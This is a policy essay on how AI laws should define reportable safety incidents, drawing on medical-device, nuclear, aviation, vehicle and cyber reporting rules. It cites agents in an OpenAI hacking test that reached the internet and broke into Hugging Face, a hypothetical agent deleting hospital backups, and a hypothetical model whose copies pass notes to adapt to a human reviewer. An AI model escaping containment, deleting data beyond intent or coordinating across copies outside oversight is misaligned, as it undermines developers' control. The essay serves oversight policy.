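Arnold and Llerena had already suggested in July that reporting should instead depend on whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Unexpected behaviour and failures of safety or security would be good candidates for reporting, and the Hugging Face intrusion involved both. They would also let a company send a simple notice during an incident and provide the details afterwards. Under this rule, OpenAI could have sent a few lines on 20 July and its technical report in August.

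California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the intrusion. His view of the law may matter more than the emergency office's, because only he can seek the penalty for failing to report. If he decided that the deception item applied, Snow's statement would presumably help OpenAI argue that it had interpreted the law reasonably, but probably would not stop him from bringing a case.

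On 18 November, California published broad recommendations for AI safety legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state's Department of Technology must also make its first recommendations on updating SB 53 by 1 January 2027. That review concerns only who has to comply, so the department could meet the deadline without considering what counts as an incident.

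## How other safety laws define events nobody planned

Regulators dealt with unplanned events long before frontier models existed. US rules for medical devices, nuclear plants, aircraft, automated vehicles and computer networks all define which unexpected events someone must report. Several require a report even when no one has been hurt, whereas California's AI law mostly does not.

### Medical devices

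Under the federal rule that LegalFix reproduces, a medical device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications "or otherwise perform as intended". The specifications include every claim in the device's labelling, according to UTMB's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition*, a policy page from a university hospital in Texas. This definition is almost as broad as the opening of the Senate bill's definition, and it covers a drip pump with a faulty backlight.

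The manufacturer has to report a harmless malfunction only if it would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. rapath's *21 CFR Part 803*, an unofficial guide, includes this recurrence test in its summary of the rule. Suppose a pump stops mid-dose, but a nurse beside it restarts it within seconds. The manufacturer has to assume that a pump will stop again and work out what would probably happen, perhaps at night with nobody in the room. It doesn't have to estimate how often pumps will stop, which is usually harder to know. The test therefore covers near misses without a separate clause for them.

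How much the reporting rule covers depends on how "likely" is interpreted. UTMB treats a malfunction as reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence "is not remote". That is broader than the ordinary meaning of "likely", which would exclude a one-in-twenty chance even though such a chance isn't remote.

A neighbouring rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US agencies' rules, governs studies of devices already on sale. It counts any deviation from a device's specifications or intended use as a failure. Device law uses this very broad definition for research and a narrower one for compulsory reports. That gives some support for using the Senate bill's definition only in its testing programme.

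Both Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can change the reporting test. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting*, Congress adopted a single reporting standard in 1992, and the agency followed with new rules in 1993 and 1995.

### Nuclear plants

The operator of a nuclear plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within eight hours if the plant is in "an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety". This duty is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. Operators analyse in advance how a plant would behave in many kinds of accident, such as a broken pipe or a power cut. An unanalysed condition is one that this analysis did not cover. For example, if engineers discover that a flood in one room would disable two cooling pumps that the analysis had treated as independent,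 the operator may have to report it even though nothing has flooded.

The duty applies whether or not anyone could have foreseen the problem. Applying it requires a written analysis that shows what people had considered, and a judgement about how much safety has declined.

The Code of Federal Regulations also requires operators to report anything that, when discovered, "could have prevented" a system from shutting down the reactor, removing heat, containing radioactive material or limiting the effects of an accident. They don't have to report a single broken component if a working backup in the same system could do the same job. They have four hours to report an event that makes the emergency cooling system discharge water into the reactor's coolant, or "should have" made it do so, which means the rule also covers a safeguard that fails to start when it is needed.

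While an event continues, the operator must also pass on information about plant behaviour "that is not understood", including readings its engineers cannot explain. This requirement is unusual in a reporting law.

The NRC once had a broader trigger, which required a report whenever a plant was outside its design basis, meaning the conditions and requirements its designers had worked to. The NRC proposed deleting it because it sometimes produced reports of events "with little safety significance". To keep reports of design problems that could affect similar parts elsewhere in the plant, it also proposed a new item on degraded components. Most commenters strongly objected to the new item, arguing that the remaining items would still capture any significant event, according to the October 2000 notice on govinfo.gov.

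The current rule has no design-basis trigger. This is a problem for proposals to require a report whenever an AI system departs from its design. Departure alone proved too broad a trigger even for nuclear plants, which have far better design documents than AI systems do.

Even the narrower test has needed explanation, and the NRC issued further guidance on degraded and unanalysed conditions after examining notifications that operators had submitted and those they had later retracted. Retraction is useful under an eight-hour deadline because an operator can report first and finish the analysis afterwards.

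*10 C.F.R. § 53.1630*, a separate rule for commercial nuclear plants, does cover an "unplanned movement" of a significant amount of radioactive material within the plant. The word "unplanned" causes little trouble there because operators plan such movements and can measure the material. An AI agent, by contrast, may take thousands of steps that nobody planned individually.

### Aircraft

Aviation law defines incidents broadly but has a much narrower duty to report them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* defines an accident as an occurrence involving death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and an incident as any other occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". An incident could include a tired pilot or a worn tyre. Operators must immediately notify the National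 Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) only of accidents, overdue aircraft they believe have had an accident, and twelve listed kinds of serious incident.

The list includes a flight control failure, a fire in flight, and a complete loss of information from more than half of the cockpit displays. For large aircraft, it also includes an electrical or hydraulic failure that leaves the crew dependent on certain backup systems. The drafters made the necessary judgements when they wrote the list, so nobody needs to decide after an event whether the aircraft departed from its design or how bad the outcome might have been.

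Some items are near misses. One covers collision-avoidance system warnings that a pilot has to follow to avert a substantial risk of collision. These warnings must be reported even though the safeguard worked, whereas the Moran bill's near-miss item excludes events that a developer's safeguards stopped. The Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Definition of aviation accident serious incident and incident* is less specific. It defines a serious incident by circumstances indicating "a high probability of an accident", so somebody has to judge how likely an accident was.

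The item on overdue aircraft is the closest thing in aviation to an AI loss-of-control report. The operator calls because it doesn't know what has happened to the aircraft.

A list can miss a new kind of failure. The NTSB can add to its list, and did so by rule in January 2010.

### Automated vehicles

A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. It covers vehicles that drive themselves and vehicles with driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person supervises. The order applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, which is easier to establish than whether the system caused the crash. The order does not cover a driverless taxi that blocks an ambulance without contributing to a crash.

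The *AV Safety Data Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress from Representative Kevin Mullin, would cover more of these cases. It would keep the order's reporting requirements and add monthly reports on any "unplanned stoppage event". Collisions do not count, and neither do incidents that a human driver causes intentionally. A stoppage counts only if it results from the driving system, or if the system was engaged, or someone tried to engage it, in the 30 seconds beforehand.

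Companies would have to describe how each stoppage affected other people, how it ended and how many seconds passed before the company intervened. They would also have to report how many miles their vehicles had driven. The mileage is essential because 40 stoppages in a month would be a worse record for a small fleet than for a large one. The state AI laws don't require incident reports to include a comparable figure, such as the number of sessions in which an agent could have failed.

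NHTSA could tighten these requirements at any time but could not reduce their frequency or scope for ten years. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July 2025 and will lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes.

### Cyber incidents

Congress can also require reports before deciding exactly what people must report, as it did in CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022) defines a "covered cyber incident" as a substantial incident that meets criteria in a later rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The rule must also specify which organisations have to report. They will have 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

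Congress did set limits on the rule, which must require at least a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious effect on the safety of operations, a disruption of business, or certain kinds of unauthorised access. CISA must consider the "sophistication or novelty" of the tactics, so surprise is one factor. But the law excludes events that "imminently, but not actually" endanger information or systems, though organisations may report these near misses voluntarily.

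King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* explains that, under the proposed rule CISA published in April 2024, an event would count only if it endangered information or a system "without lawful authority". Because the test is authorisation, nobody would have to establish what the system was designed to do. Most of the effects the rule lists would count however they came about, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act*. Bass, Berry & Sims' *CISA Publishes Proposed Rule for Cyber Reporting* gives a brief outage of an unimportant website as an example of an event that would not count.

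CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes objections that the definition would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents. Other objections concerned the deadline. CISA (2024) reported that many commenters wanted "reasonable belief" to mean a confirmed incident, which would let an organisation delay its report by taking longer to investigate.

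Leaving the definition to an agency means CISA can amend the rule later through notice and comment, but it has been slow. The statute gave CISA 18 months from the proposal to finish the rule, or until about October 2025. CISA sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule is expected to take effect in early 2027. More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, nobody yet has a duty to report under it.

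### The five regimes side by side

| | Baseline | Harm element | Near misses | Who can revise the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Specifications, labelling claims and intended performance | Death or serious injury, either actual or likely on recurrence | Covered if they pass the recurrence test | Congress and the FDA |
| Nuclear plants | The plant's safety analysis and operating limits | No injury necessary, but an unanalysed condition must significantly degrade safety | Covered if a safety system could have failed | NRC |
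| Aircraft | Mostly none, because the list describes events | Death, serious injury or substantial damage for an accident, and usually none for a listed incident | Covered if on the list | NTSB |
| Automated vehicles | None in the crash order, which depends on whether the system was in use | A crash under the order, and none for a stoppage under the bill | Outside the order, though the bill would add stoppages | NHTSA, within limits under the bill |
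| Cyber incidents | Lawful authority | Actual danger to information or systems, with a substantial effect | Excluded, though organisations may report them voluntarily | CISA, within limits set by Congress |

Regulators can update most of these tests without a new statute, but California's emergency office cannot update the definition of a critical safety incident that way. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended that policymakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its numerical value. Their recommendation covered thresholds in general, including those for reporting adverse events.

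### What transfers to a general-purpose model

Device makers and nuclear operators compare a failure with documents written beforehand. No such document covers everything a general-purpose model might do. Almost any long agent session puts the model in a situation that nobody has analysed, so if the nuclear test were copied literally, whether such a session met it would depend entirely on the words "significantly degrades".

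The test works better for the arrangements around a model. Before a hacking test, a developer could list the assumptions that the hacking test's safety depends on, for example that agents cannot reach the internet or message each other. If one of those assumptions proved false, the hacking test would be in an unanalysed condition. Under this approach, the OpenAI team that saw an agent on the internet in May would not have needed to determine the agent's goal, but the company would still have had to decide whether the failure significantly reduced safety.

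Labelling is another partial baseline. If a developer tells customers that its agent asks before deleting files, an agent that deletes them without asking has failed to perform as claimed. But developers could reduce what they have to report by promising less.

Lists need even less documentation. An AI list could include an agent giving itself administrator access, an emergency shutdown that activated or should have activated, and a running copy of a model that the developer cannot locate. But aviation regulators drew on decades of accidents, and agents are much newer, so an AI list would probably need additions within months.

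Two of the older laws also handle tests better than the AI laws do. The nuclear rule exempts the activation of a safety system during a test only if it is part of "a pre-planned sequence". The cyber law exempts a good-faith intrusion only if the system's owner or operator specifically requested it. Neither exception would fit the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI had not planned it and Hugging Face had not requested it. Under wording like this, nobody would have needed to argue about what OpenAI designed the test to elicit.

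### A hospital's deleted backups

A hospital uses an AI agent to manage its data storage. At 7 p.m. on Friday, a technician tells the agent to free up space, and it deletes the backup copies of the patient records. A colleague happens to notice and restores them from another site by 9 a.m. on Saturday. The live records work throughout, and no patient is harmed.

California's law would not require a report, because nobody was injured. The cyber rule might not either, since the agent had permission to manage the storage and the deletion disrupted nothing. Under the nuclear approach, the copy at the other site might count as a working backup in the same system, though it would offer less protection if the same agent could delete it too.

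The recurrence test gives a more useful answer, although US law generally does not treat software for hospital administration as a medical device. The deletion was a malfunction if the hospital's intentions are the baseline, since it wanted more space and not the loss of its backups. The developer then has to assume that it happens again. Patients would be at risk if the live records failed while the backups were missing. Suppose the live records fail on one day in 500, and that a failure without backups would almost certainly injure someone. If the backups are again missing for 14 hours, the chance of injury is:

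14/24 × 1/500 ≈ 0.0012

That is about one in 860, which a developer could fairly call remote. But the colleague noticed by chance. If nobody noticed until a routine check 90 days later, the chance would be:

1 − (499/500)⁹⁰ ≈ 0.165

A chance of about one in six is not remote, although it might not be "likely" in the ordinary sense. The answer therefore depends on which parts of Saturday's good luck the developer may assume will happen again. It seems reasonable to count on a tested automatic alert that sounds whenever backups disappear, but not on a colleague who happens to look. A recurrence test for AI should specify what the developer may assume, and whether "likely" means anything more than "not remote".

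A general-purpose agent raises a further problem because the same fault may recur where it would do more harm. A drip pump will nearly always be treating a patient when it fails, but a toy shop might also use the storage agent, and losing its backups would injure nobody. If the developer considers only other toy shops, it has nothing to report, even though the same fault could later delete a hospital's backups. If it has to consider every imaginable customer, it must report almost any unwanted deletion.

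A sensible middle course is to consider the settings where the developer knows, or should expect, that customers use the agent. The toy shop's deletion would then be reportable if hospitals used the same agent and their backups were equally exposed. The developer would not need to know why the model deleted the files or how often it will do so again, but it would need to know roughly who its customers are, which is harder when other companies build the model into their own products.

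## Precise triggers against broad coverage

Even the recurrence test depends on words such as "likely" and "should expect", and a drafter who cut every such word would have only a list left. Any law that relies on a list will miss some failures, because nobody can list the ones that nobody has thought of. But people must be able to know what a law requires before it penalises them, and a law that relies on an open phrase will leave developers unsure what to report.

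Both problems are a little less serious than they sound. A list can include any escape from a sandbox, however it happens. Uncertainty also matters less when a company loses little by guessing wrong.

A hypothetical failure helps compare the drafting methods. A developer finds that its coding model has been leaving short notes in customers' programs, and that later copies of the model read the notes and act on them. In one note, the model warns that a test is slow. In another, it records that a human reviewer rejects long changes, and later copies respond by splitting their work into small ones. Nobody told the model to leave notes or told it not to. The notes are not hidden, and nobody has lost anything, but the developer had assumed that separate copies could not influence each other.

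### Open texture

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, but the word alone doesn't settle whether a child's electric toy car is one. Hart called this feature of general language "open texture".

He traced it partly to legislators' inability to foresee every combination of circumstances, and partly to their not having fully decided what they want. When they banned vehicles, they were thinking of cars, and chose quiet over the convenience of drivers. They had not considered whether to give up a little quiet so that children could enjoy toy cars, so somebody has to decide that when the first toy car arrives.

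Loss of control also has clear and unclear cases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are about as clear a case as the car, at least in the ordinary sense of the words. The forklift that stopped eight seconds late and the notes in customers' programs are closer to the toy car. Clarifying what the words mean would not settle whether the notes count, because no legislature has decided whether it wants to hear about harmless messages between copies of a model.

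Hart thought that when cases vary in ways nobody can predict, a legislature could sensibly set a broad standard and leave an expert body to make detailed rules under it.

### How often a case recurs

The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of these approaches in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). In his terms, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas officials decide what a standard requires afterwards, when they apply it. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. A rule can be long and complex, because the distinction depends on when the content is decided.

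A rule costs more to write, because somebody has to study the problem first. A standard costs more each time someone uses it, because companies pay for advice on what it means and officials have to work out the answer afresh. How often the case recurs therefore has a large effect on which is cheaper. Suppose that a rule costs $2 million to write and $5,000 to apply to each event, while a standard costs $200,000 to write and $50,000 to apply. The two cost the same when the number of events is:

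(2,000,000 − 200,000) / (50,000 − 5,000) = 40

If agents ignore stop commands thousands of times a year, a rule on stop commands will soon justify the effort of writing it. A rule about notes in customers' programs isn't worth writing when a single developer has found them once. Most unforeseen failures are rare when they first appear, so if effort is the only consideration, they belong under a standard. Some will become common, and it then makes sense to write rules for them.

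This argument about cost leaves out missed reports, which matter here. A rule that doesn't cover the first case of a new failure costs nothing to apply to that case, but it also produces no report of it.

### Fair notice

In the United States, a law can be too vague to enforce. The Constitution forbids the government from taking liberty or property without due process. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a penal law violates this requirement if it is so vague that people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Courts have since also stressed the danger that a vague law lets officials choose whom to punish.

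The Court applies the doctrine more strictly to some laws than to others. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a shop that sold drug accessories, it said it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation because a company can study the law and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. It also tolerates more vagueness when penalties are civil, because they are less severe than criminal ones, and when a law penalises only people who knew what they were doing.

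Those reasons favour a broad reporting duty. An AI developer has lawyers, and the report under California's law is a short statement of what happened, so an unnecessary report takes little time. The doctrine is a stronger objection to the penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, and it can apply to civil penalties. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Court set aside the broadcasting regulator's decisions against two networks, including fines of more than $1 million, because the regulator had not told them beforehand that brief swearing or nudity could break its rules.

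A drafter can use this difference by requiring reports under a broad phrase but penalising a company only if it knew the phrase applied, or if no reasonable reading would have excused not reporting. The regulator could also give rulings in advance. A developer unsure whether to report the notes could describe them to the regulator without naming a customer, and that description would in practice already be a report.

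### A list with an open last item

The most familiar method is to list the events that drafters can foresee and end with a catch-all clause, such as "or any other serious safety event". Developers know that the law covers the listed events, and the catch-all is meant to cover any other serious ones.

Catch-all clauses often cover less than they seem to, because courts interpret them in light of the other items in the list. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman had thrown undersized fish overboard to hide them from an inspector. Prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying "any record, document, or tangible object". Although a fish is a tangible object in the ordinary sense, the Supreme Court decided that in this list the words covered only things that record or preserve information. Similarly, if every listed AI incident involves an injury or an attack, a court may decide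 that the catch-all must too, which would exclude the notes. Drafters can reduce this risk by including a few harmless events in the list.

A court can also strike down a catch-all clause for being too vague. In *Johnson v. United States*, decided the same year, the Court struck down the last item in a list of violent crimes, which covered any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to apply these words to an imagined typical version of the crime, not to what the defendant had done. The Court added that it did not generally doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. An AI law should therefore tie its last item to what the model did in the incident rather than to what models of that kind tend to do. The Moran bill's rulemaking item avoids this problem but misses the first event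 of each new kind.

Broad wording in one part of a definition also achieves little if another part narrows it. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI law, published on 2 June 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents, including "dangerous model behavior". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology. The phrase "dangerous model behavior" is very broad, but the blueprint limits the duty to incidents "involving deployed models". The Hugging Face intrusion happened six weeks later, and the blueprint would have covered it only because about 5 per cent of the agents ran on a public model. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models under training or evaluation as well, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

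### Loose wording for light duties

Another method is to use different definitions for different duties, as Arnold and Llerena suggest. A law on these lines might have three tiers:

- A developer sends a few lines whenever a model does something that defeats an assumption its safety depends on.
- It investigates and files a full account if the event also caused a stated loss, or gave the model access that nobody had authorised.
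- The government can order a shutdown only if officials can point to facts showing a present danger to life or to essential services.

The notes would fall into the first tier, because the developer had assumed that copies could not influence each other. It is arguable whether safety depended on that assumption, but an unnecessary notice is only a small burden. Nobody could use the first tier's wording to justify switching off the model.

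Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all rely on the term. These provisions need different degrees of precision. A company can evaluate its model for a loosely described danger and lose only some time, but an employee sacked for reporting a "severe risk" needs to show a court that it was one. A company facing a claim for damages needs to know what standard it failed to meet. Khan notes that liability laws usually rest on conduct, such as negligence, and not only on how bad the harm was.

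California may soon face the same choice. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations Governor Newsom released on 18 November would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If both used a single definition of a dangerous incident, it would probably have to be as narrow as the shutdown power requires, and the reporting duty would then miss most of the incidents it is meant to capture.

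Tiers work only if the light duty remains a small burden, so the law has to limit both the length of a notice and how insurers, plaintiffs and licensing officials can use it.

### Reasonable belief, with the details later

A law could also combine New York's "reasonable belief" standard with the supplementary reports in the Moran bill before the U.S. Congress. A company could then report before it is certain what happened, and correct its report later.

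This method does not resolve uncertainty about what words mean. The developer in the example can establish every relevant fact in an afternoon by reading the notes and logs, and still not know whether it has "lost control" of anything. Asking what it reasonably believes raises the same question, because its belief depends on what the phrase means.

Under this method, companies also need a right to retract mistaken reports, like the one nuclear operators have. Without it, they will hesitate to report.

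### Who may change the wording

No drafting method will catch everything, so it matters who can repair the definition and how quickly.

| | Who can change what developers report | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The legislature | The yearly recommendations cover only the definitions of who must comply |
| New York, RAISE Act | The new office in the Department of Financial Services, by rule | It can implement the definition and consider additional reporting, but cannot rewrite the Act |
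| Illinois | The legislature | The law gives no explicit rulemaking power |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | The Secretary of Commerce, by rule | Rules must implement the Act, with yearly recommendations on key definitions from 2028 |
| Moran bill | The Secretary of Commerce, by rule | Additions must relate to serious harm to national security or public safety |

Gluck contrasts California's recommendations with New York's direct rulemaking, and the difference could matter most for speed. A California bill normally takes effect on the 1 January after the governor signs it. If somebody discovered a new kind of failure in September 2026, just after the legislative session ended, an ordinary bill to cover it would probably take effect in January 2028. New York's office could propose a rule within weeks and adopt it after a public comment period.

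Agencies can be slow too. Khan warns that defining "critical safety incident" could take as long as defining a reportable incident under the 2022 cyber law. A statute should therefore contain a usable definition and give the agency power to improve it.

Implementing rules also have limits. New York's office could use a rule on the meaning of "loss of control" to explain that a forklift that stops eight seconds late is out of control, but it could not use that rule to delete the legislature's words "causing death or bodily injury". To learn about the notes, the office would have to use its separate power to consider additional reporting.

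The Great American AI Act would have combined the two routes. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 to gather comments before introducing a bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). Under the draft, the Secretary of Commerce could make rules, and the director of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, would recommend changes to key definitions every year.

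Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's original definition of an incident, which required no actual harm but left out deception of the developer. The draft set the same 15-day deadline as California. By the time its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the drafters had added deception and cut the deadline to 72 hours. These changes took seven weeks, but they could take a legislature years once a law is in force.

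Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers rulemaking perhaps the draft's greatest institutional advantage over state laws. He argues that the Commerce Department has decades of practice in writing technical rules, while a New York financial regulator may face practical and constitutional limits in regulating software companies in California. But he doubts that the department's current leadership would make the work a priority, and he opposed the draft as written because it would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years.

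Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before federal definitions and tests exist, nobody will have a working duty to report. Congress could avoid this by overriding a state's reporting duty only once the federal one is in operation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only less strict state laws and to expand incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Trahan's version may matter more than the one she and Obernolte wrote together.

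### What would change a regulator's mind

The last method, which Arnold and Llerena proposed after the Hugging Face intrusion, is to ask whether news of an event would change how the government or the public understands the risks. Developers would still have to report loss of control or deception, along with any other event that met this test.

This test follows from what the reports are for. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. If that is its purpose, a trigger based on how much officials can learn from an event fits better than one based on who got hurt.

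A small calculation shows how the test would treat the notes. Suppose a well-informed official thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that copies of this model pass instructions to each other in ways the developer does not control. If they do, there is a 90 per cent chance that a search of customers' programs will turn up notes like these. If they don't, there is a 5 per cent chance of finding something that looks similar, such as comments that customers wrote themselves. After one report, the official's estimate should be:

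(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

One harmless discovery has raised the estimate from 2 to 27 per cent, so the developer should report it. If searches at other customers are independent, a second report raises the estimate to about 87 per cent and a third to about 99 per cent. A fourth adds less than one percentage point. The test therefore covers new failures that nobody has listed, and the duty to report weakens as a failure becomes familiar. Arnold and Llerena likewise say that some events will matter less once people understand them.

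The obvious weakness is that the developer doesn't know what the official believes. The developer may also be tempted to say that it expected the notes and that any competent official would have too. The agency could address both problems by publishing a list of behaviours it already knows about. Developers would report behaviour similar to a listed one only in periodic totals, and would send a notice about anything else. Each new entry would turn part of the standard into a rule, roughly as Kaplow recommends for recurring cases.

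American companies are already subject to a test of this kind. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material to shareholders if there is a substantial likelihood that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to a reasonable investor. Lawyers complain that this standard is vague, but they apply it every day, and companies can face heavy liability if they get it wrong. They have decades of court decisions to guide them. An AI developer would have none at first, which is a good reason to start with mild penalties and to keep a list of definite events alongside the test.

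### Too many reports, or too few tests

The commonest objection to broad wording is that officials will drown in reports. Khan thinks the definition of an incident will decide whether a reporting system captures real events or "collapses into noise or nothing". The number of developers helps here. She counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each sent ten short notices a week, and an analyst needed half an hour for each, the work would take:

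5 × 10 × 0.5 = 25 hours a week

That is less than one full-time job. The workload would be far higher if automatic monitoring sent a notice for every odd session, so the law should let developers group events with the same cause. An analyst could still overlook the one notice that matters. Ziosi lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

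The more serious objection is that a duty to report could discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena observe that if the duty begins only with a risk assessment, and no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, a company gains by doing it badly or not at all. Letting companies combine and anonymise their findings would weaken that incentive. Requiring independent safety testing would be a stronger remedy, because a developer could not avoid a finding by declining to test. The November recommendations in California would require such testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News.

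That answer depends on the quality of the testers. Bullock expects that if AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will compete to give the companies the least trouble, unless an agency sets minimum requirements for their work.

### Power for agencies and influence for companies

Giving an agency power over a definition also lets it decide, to some extent, who has broken the law. Khan remarks that the counterpart of an "adaptive" institution is a "discretionary" one. Federal law partly limits this discretion, because an agency that changes a binding rule generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons, and companies can challenge the result in court. Khan criticises OpenAI's blueprint for leaving this process out, because the process protects the public from quiet deals and lets companies plan ahead.

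Courts have also become less willing to let agencies find large powers in vague statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, although it accepted that Congress may expressly give an agency the power to define a term. A legislature that wants an agency to update the definition of "critical safety incident" should therefore say so explicitly in the statute. It can also limit that power. For example, it could let the agency add kinds of event to the reporting duty but not raise penalties or widen the grounds for a shutdown. Each addition could lapse after two years unless the legislature adopted it.

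The companies' influence is harder to deal with, because they employ most of the people who understand the models. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its measurements together with frontier developers. Khan warns that a neutral law based on industry-written benchmarks is in effect an industry regime. She accepts that some industry input is unavoidable, but says the agency should publish its methods, have independent experts check them, and keep the final say over the text. She also points to recusal rules and cooling-off periods for staff who move between companies and government.

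There are few independent experts. According to the Carnegie report's list of contributors, since finishing their work, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined California's emergency office, which receives the SB 53 reports. Nothing suggests that these moves affected what they wrote, and the emergency office presumably needs people with their expertise. A rule that excluded everyone with ties to a developer would leave few people to write the definitions.

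Khan's conditions also do not cover the first step, in which a company decides how to describe something only it has seen. The developer that found the notes could call them "comments that improve efficiency", and an official with no other information would probably file the description without following up. The Moran bill would let the Secretary of Commerce demand records and compel testimony to check whether a developer had complied. With that power, an official could read the note about the reviewer who rejects long changes.
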